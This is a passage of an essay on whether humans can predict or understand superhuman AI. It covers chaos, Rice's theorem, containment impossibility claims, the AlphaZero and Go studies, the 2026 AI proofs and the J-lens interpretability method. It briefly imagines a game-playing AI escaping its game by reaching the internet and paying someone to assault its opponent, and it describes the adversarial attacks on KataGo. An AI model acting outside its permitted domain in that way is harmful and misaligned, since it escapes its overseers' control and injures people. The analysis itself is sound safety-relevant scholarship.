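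An agent's goals might also change. *more on predicting agents* argues that an agent will probably change its goals as it comes to understand more, partly because a fixed goal makes the agent easier for opponents to exploit. A reader replied that an agent judging by its present goals would normally see such a change as a mistake, because its future self would work towards something else. The reply seems right for an agent that deliberately chooses its own changes, but it is less reassuring about one whose goals shift by accident or because somebody else retrains it.

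Even a correct forecast covers only what the goal specifies. The friend could reach the airport by driving through every red light. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that there are endless ways for an AI to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them have harmful side effects. The passenger trusts his friend partly because he knows many of the friend's other goals, such as not running anyone over.

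The outcome is predictable only if the agent is also much more competent than whatever stands in its way. If two equally strong programs play each other, a spectator can know that both are trying to win but not which one will.

### Where more intelligence helps less

Some limits on competence remain however intelligent an agent is. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two kinds of task at which a superintelligence could barely outdo people. Some tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses, are so easy that people are already nearly perfect at them. Others are so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well, and their main example is predicting chaotic systems.

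In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Suppose an error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error exceeds some limit. The number of useful days is:

log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

If the starting error is 1/1,024 of the limit and doubles every day, the forecast is useful for 10 days, because 2^10 is 1,024. Each extra 10 days requires measurements about a thousand times as precise, so a 30-day forecast requires measurements about a million times as precise. Quantum physics restricts how far precision can improve, because it doesn't allow perfectly precise measurements of everything that matters.

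Heninger and Johnson wrote that real weather simulations predict less accurately than historical averages after about ten days. Better methods may extend this limit, but the arithmetic suggests not by much. Historical averages still let us predict that a July in London will be warmer than the following January. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also change unpredictably.

They suspect that chaos in the brain also makes important parts of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Individual neurons and small networks can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how much this affects what a person does. A manipulator also may not need a detailed forecast, just as advertisers can increase sales without being able to predict what any one customer will do.

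An agent can often achieve a goal in unpredictable surroundings by adjusting as it goes. A thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast, and a driver doesn't need to know in advance where every other car will be. Chaos matters most when an agent has to commit early and can't adjust later.

Such limits also let people predict some things that a more capable agent can't do. If it is impossible to forecast the weather on a particular day next year, a superintelligence can't do it either. Similarly, chemistry implies that even an extremely intelligent agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another participant in the 1998 debate, thought that the laws of physics would let people rule out some futures, even if their predictions became much less reliable.

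### Surprises from weaker minds

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't imagine in advance all the options it might use. Even a program less competent than people can be uncontainable if it searches among options they tend to overlook.

Engineers might use a simple program to design a simulated creature that travels as far as possible in ten seconds, expecting it to have legs. The program could try millions of random shapes and select a tall tower that falls over, because its top lands a long way from where it started. The program has no built-in knowledge of walking or falling, and its designs may be worse than an engineer's in every other respect. The tower surprises people because the program lacks their assumptions about what the task involves.

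How much people can predict depends on the domain as well as the agent. A novice can't imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but Arbital points out that she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. Her confidence depends on the program having no way to act outside the game. Although noughts and crosses is a simple game, a computer playing it is part of a complex world, and a sufficiently advanced player might use its own circuits as a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

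Under strong cognitive uncontainability, people wouldn't recognise that an agent's strategy would work even if they saw it beforehand. People in the 11th century might have understood a plan to cool a house with river water, but a drawing of an air conditioner would have meant nothing to them because they didn't know the physics that makes it work. A patient teacher could have explained that physics, though, so this example doesn't show a cognitive horizon.

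### Rice's theorem

Some people cite a result from computer science, Rice's theorem (1953), as a firmer barrier to prediction. The theorem concerns the behaviour of programs, meaning which outputs they produce for which inputs. It states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property. An example of such a property is printing the number 7 for at least one input.

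The proof starts from Turing's discovery that no program can decide in every case whether another program will eventually stop. Suppose a program, H, could do this. A programmer could then write a program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H's result is "stops", D runs forever, and if it is "runs forever", D stops. H's result is therefore wrong when D receives its own text, so H can't exist.

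Suppose that a program C could always detect whether a program ever prints 7. To find out whether some program P stops on an input x, a programmer could write a new program, Q, that runs P on x with the output switched off and then prints 7. Q prints 7 if P stops and prints nothing if P runs forever, so running C on Q would show whether P stops. No program can determine that in every case, so C can't exist either.

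The same method works for other properties. Instead of printing 7, Q can imitate a program that has the property. (If programs that never produce output already have the property, the proof uses the opposite property.) *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) replaces the second step with an instruction to harm humans. It concludes that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people, and that a general method for containing a superintelligence is therefore impossible.

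Rice's theorem rules out methods that work for every program, but it doesn't prevent proofs about particular ones. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that doubles any whole number it receives will never output an odd one. Engineers can prove things about much longer programs too, especially if they write them with proof in mind. They can also use a checker that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "don't know", and refuse to run any program that gets a "don't know". By Rice's theorem, a checker that never makes a mistake must answer "don't know" for some programs, but those may not include the one the engineers want to run.

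Whether a program will ever print 7 can be undecidable, but a deadline makes the question decidable. Anyone can find out whether the program prints 7 in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. This may take too long, or be too dangerous if the program controls something in the real world, but those are practical difficulties, not consequences of the theorem.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

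Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict what a smarter-than-human system will do to achieve its objectives, even if they know its final goals. His proof applies the argument from copying to a superintelligence instead of the chess champion. He repeats it in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

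The proof therefore has the same limits as Vinge's principle, and Yampolskiy accepts several of them. He says the proof doesn't rule out better-than-chance predictions, and he thinks people can often predict an overall outcome. He suggests as a rule of thumb that an agent will surprise an observer in proportion to how much more intelligent it is. Yudkowsky's comparison of the two chess players gives a reason to doubt this. If both players are far better than the observer, she may make the same guesses about each and be surprised about equally often, even if one player is much better than the other.

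Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem and Stephen Wolfram's claim that nobody can predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But he reports a result that limits Wolfram's claim. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, and found that a simpler model can predict the large-scale behaviour of some systems even when no shortcut can predict their details. Similarly, a person can't follow every molecule in a heated kettle but can predict that the water will boil.

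He concludes that unpredictability will always make it impossible to build AI that is 100 per cent safe, although people can still make AI safer. If "100 per cent safe" means absolute certainty about how a machine will behave in the real world, he is probably right, but bridges aren't 100 per cent safe in that sense either. Engineers work out the range of loads a bridge must carry and add a margin, without predicting the path of every lorry that will cross it. How well this approach would work for a superintelligence depends on whether people can limit what it is able to do, which his proof doesn't address.

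Undecidability doesn't depend on intelligence either. A program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since Goldbach raised it in 1742. The program has no goals and learns nothing, yet its behaviour is much harder to predict than that of a capable driver on the way to an airport.

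The theorems also apply to more capable predictors. A superintelligence that runs on an ordinary computer is itself a program, so no amount of speed or memory would let it decide in every case whether another program will stop. It could settle many more cases than people can, and faster. But Rice's theorem doesn't identify those cases, so we can't use it to find a limit on prediction that applies to humans but not to machines.

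## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

Computer programs have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, and in 2026 they began producing proofs that mathematicians had sought for decades. In these fields we can watch people try to understand systems that outperform them. If people have a cognitive horizon, there should be things in these fields that they can't learn, however well they are taught. But these systems may be no better than people outside their own fields.

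### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas that people lack and tried to teach some of them to four top grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number, so that the weighted sum measures how strongly the concept is present. To find the weights, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with lines it rejected. They looked for the simplest set of weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step. For example, if the preferred line produced the numbers 5, 2, 7 and a rejected line produced 1, 2, 7, they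 could put all the weight on the first number. For concepts that describe something to avoid, they reversed the comparison.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas the program had learned late in training.

Many of the resulting concepts could already have been familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. One filter tested whether each concept could be taught. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others to see whether it learned more than it would from random positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

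The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed the network 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the network's response to the AlphaZero positions than to the human ones. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 initial concepts, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

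Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The numbers of correct answers below follow from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 (0%) | 5 (42%) |
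| 2 | 12 | 4 (33%) | 7 (58%) |
| 3 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 5 (42%) |
| 4 | 16 | 6 (38%) | 7 (44%) |
| All | 52 | 13 (25%) | 24 (46%) |

All four grandmasters improved, though one solved only one more puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions instead. The scores are therefore only modest evidence that the lessons worked.

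The players' comments are better evidence that they followed the reasons for AlphaZero's moves and didn't just guess the moves more often. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn that was sheltering its own king. The grandmaster solving it called this "not natural" but could explain how the preparatory move stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. This player solved none of the first four puzzles on that concept, then two of the next four.

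One player failed to learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The player found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected its move in a later one. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that chess players learn rules, such as getting the king to safety early, that make some good plans hard to take seriously.

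The study suggests that people can learn at least some chess ideas that they hadn't found themselves. It can't show that they could learn all of AlphaZero's ideas, because the researchers discarded most of the concepts before a grandmaster saw them. Some of those were probably useless, but others may have been valuable and very hard to teach. The teachability filter may well have removed any ideas that no person could learn.

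### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in one game astonished Lee and the commentators, and players still discuss it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) studied what happened to human play afterwards, using a superhuman Go program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021.

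Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo's victory. Shin and colleagues argue that people picked up new ideas from machines and then came up with more of their own.

This study is far larger than the chess experiment and covers real games, but it measures performance, not understanding. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. Another Go program rated the moves, so copied ones would tend to score well. Novelty doesn't rule out copying, since a move can be new to human play and still come from a computer. Improvement late in a game, when almost certainly nobody has studied the position, would be better evidence that players had absorbed general ideas.

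### A blind spot in a stronger player

People can also understand part of a system that would normally beat them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their programs won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though they did not play Go well. They got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, because KataGo did not detect the danger in time.

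Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs consistently, without computer help during the game. It also worked on other Go programs that the researchers had not trained against. Someone who knows the trick can correctly predict that a player who is much stronger overall will make a serious mistake and lose to her, even though their playing strengths would normally suggest that she would lose.

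Her understanding is partial, since she may still have no idea why KataGo plays as it does in an ordinary game. People also needed another program to find the weakness, and even versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack remained vulnerable. The result is good evidence that people can understand some of the play of a system that is stronger than they are overall. It is weaker evidence about a system that is stronger in every kind of position.

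### Checking a proof and understanding it

In mathematics, people can be certain that a machine is right without knowing why. They can also check a simple fact without seeing why it is true. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A reader can check this by starting with 1 = 1² and showing that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, always turns n² into (n + 1)². To see why it is true, the reader can draw a square of dots and add an L-shaped border along two sides. The border of a 3-by-3 square has 7 dots and makes a 4-by-4 square, and each later border needs two more dots than the last. Both arguments are valid, but many people would feel that only the second explains the result.

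The mathematician Pierre Deligne says that a proof is useful both for making sure that a statement is true and for understanding it, particularly by relating it to other statements (in Ruelle, 2022, *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*). Lean, a programming language for proofs, helps people make sure that a statement is true. A Lean file contains a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules.

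Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean will accept an easy proof, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number, but that won't help prove the conjecture. Experts therefore have to check the statement and its definitions for mistakes and extra assumptions, but they don't have to read the proof, which may be millions of times longer.

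The mathematical physicist David Ruelle thinks that human mathematics has natural limits, partly because some short statements have extremely long proofs. Such statements exist because, as Turing discovered, no program can decide in every case whether another program will stop. If a program does stop, a record of its run proves it. Suppose a computer could always calculate, from the program's text, a maximum length for the shortest such proof. It could then check every possible proof up to that length and, if none worked, conclude that the program never stops. This would decide every case, which is impossible, so no computer can always calculate such a maximum.

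Ruelle argues that people cope with their small working memory by giving structures short names, such as "group", and reasoning with those names. He concludes that the theorems people can properly understand are a rather limited part of mathematics. One proof about groups took 255 pages in 1963, and the classification of the finite simple groups later took 10,000 to 20,000 pages. A person might check a long computer proof step by step, but Ruelle wouldn't count that as understanding it as a whole.

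This is a strong argument that some proofs are too long for anyone to take in, but it doesn't identify which ones. A newly named structure can also greatly shorten an old proof, so the length of the first proof doesn't show how hard the result will be to understand later.

### How mathematicians received OpenAI's proofs

On 6 October 2026, a month after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems, most of them the work of an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts claim to solve 63 per cent of the 372 problems completely and special cases of another 27 per cent.

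About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results in the 700 AI mathematical works OpenAI published to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which are the majority. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he had looked at cited other people's work better.

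Even specialists struggled to read some of the papers. In an article republished by Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

But mathematicians also recognised some of the methods. Roman Sauer, a contributor to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. He found it, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that seemed unrelated. The model had used a human idea where Sauer hadn't expected it, so this example isn't evidence of a concept that people can't form.

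In the same collection, Henry Wilton estimated that checking and digesting the solutions to the problems he cared about would take months. The mathematicians had also received hundreds of papers at once, many of them badly written. Their difficulties in the first few days are therefore weak evidence of a limit on what humans can understand.

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said in November that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work. He didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, but he could use the result without following the reasons for it.

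Even a Lean proof may not confirm the argument people are reading. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone could then study the paper for months and still not understand the proof the computer checked.

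### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

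Alpöge did not publish a version of the claimed proof for people to read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he considered the machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages unreadable. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

This is probably the clearest case of a proof that people have good reason to accept but nobody fully understands. One person reading 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish the draft. It is at least 12 times as long as the proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which took many mathematicians decades to write.

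However, people understand some of the strategy. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One step of that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, so he looked for a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the new proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people created.

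The main obstacle for now therefore seems to be that the argument is long and poorly explained. Alpöge intends to understand it and write it up properly. If mathematicians reduce it to a few hundred pages over the next decade, that will be an example of slow learning. They could gain more than certainty from this work. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Pasten compares a correct and understood proof to a Rosetta Stone between branches of mathematics whose connections are only partly known.

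### Reading a model's intermediate steps

Researchers can also study a system's reasoning by looking inside it. In July 2026, Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method for finding which parts of a language model's internal processing the model could put into words (Gurnee et al., 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which modifies a long list of numbers. The list at the last layer determines the next word. If h is the list at some earlier layer, the lens uses the matrix:

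J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

This describes how a small change in h affects the final list, for the next word and later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts to find which words the model is generally ready to output, rather than those it happens to output in one context. Multiplying h by J, then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words describe what the model is representing at that point.

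In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. At one point in the copying, the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word was in the output. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. When they replaced the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby", which showed that the pattern the lens had found affected the answer.

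The patterns that the lens can express in a few words accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's internal activity. For the pattern that represents a particular concept, the median share was only 6 to 7 per cent. But this small part affected what the model said far more than the rest did. Replacing it put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials, while replacing the rest did so in 5 per cent.

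At least 90 per cent of the variance therefore can't be put into words using the lens. The share of the computation that humans can't understand may be different, because variance measures how much the numbers change rather than how much they contribute to the result. Researchers can also study some of the remainder with other methods. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning, which suggests that the readable part is unusually important for the kind of thinking people most want to follow.

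The model can follow a rule that a person reading only the lens would miss. When it had to continue a passage where the next word should be an adjective, it supplied one, but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked which part of speech came next.

The lens is also poorly suited to finding the sort of concept McGinn has in mind. It describes everything in words from the model's vocabulary, and its basic version is limited to single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A concept with no word in any human language could appear only as an odd mixture of familiar words, or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues show that people can follow some of a model's intermediate steps, but their method can't show that people could understand the rest.

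### Telling a horizon from slow learning

A failure to understand a machine could come from too little time, a bad explanation or a missing human ability. Researchers could tell these apart by extending the chess experiment. They would spend years teaching the concepts that proved hardest to teach to hundreds of strong players, while a comparison group studied ordinary positions for just as long.

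Players whose scores on new puzzles rose from 25 per cent to 30 and then 34 would be learning slowly. If their scores stayed at 25 per cent while they improved on other concepts, that would look more like a limit on what they could understand. The researchers would still have to show that the lessons were good enough, which they could do with Schut and colleagues' student program. If a program that started no stronger than the players learned the concept from the same examples, the examples must have contained what was needed to learn it.

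Even then, the players might need the idea in a different form. A horizon would become likely only if other kinds of teaching also failed, including explanations from machines that had taught people many other things. None of the chess or Go studies has come close to this. They tested people on ideas that had already proved teachable, or measured how well people played.

In mathematics, a good test of understanding is whether people can use the ideas in a proof to solve new problems. Suppose that after 50 years of teaching by machines, no mathematician could adapt any of the central ideas in the Riemann proof, while AI systems did so routinely. This would be serious evidence for a horizon. The evidence would be stronger if the ideas were short to state, because people might fail to follow a very long argument only because they can't hold enough of it in memory. Ruelle's long proofs pose this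 kind of problem, and a long enough proof would be beyond any machine too.
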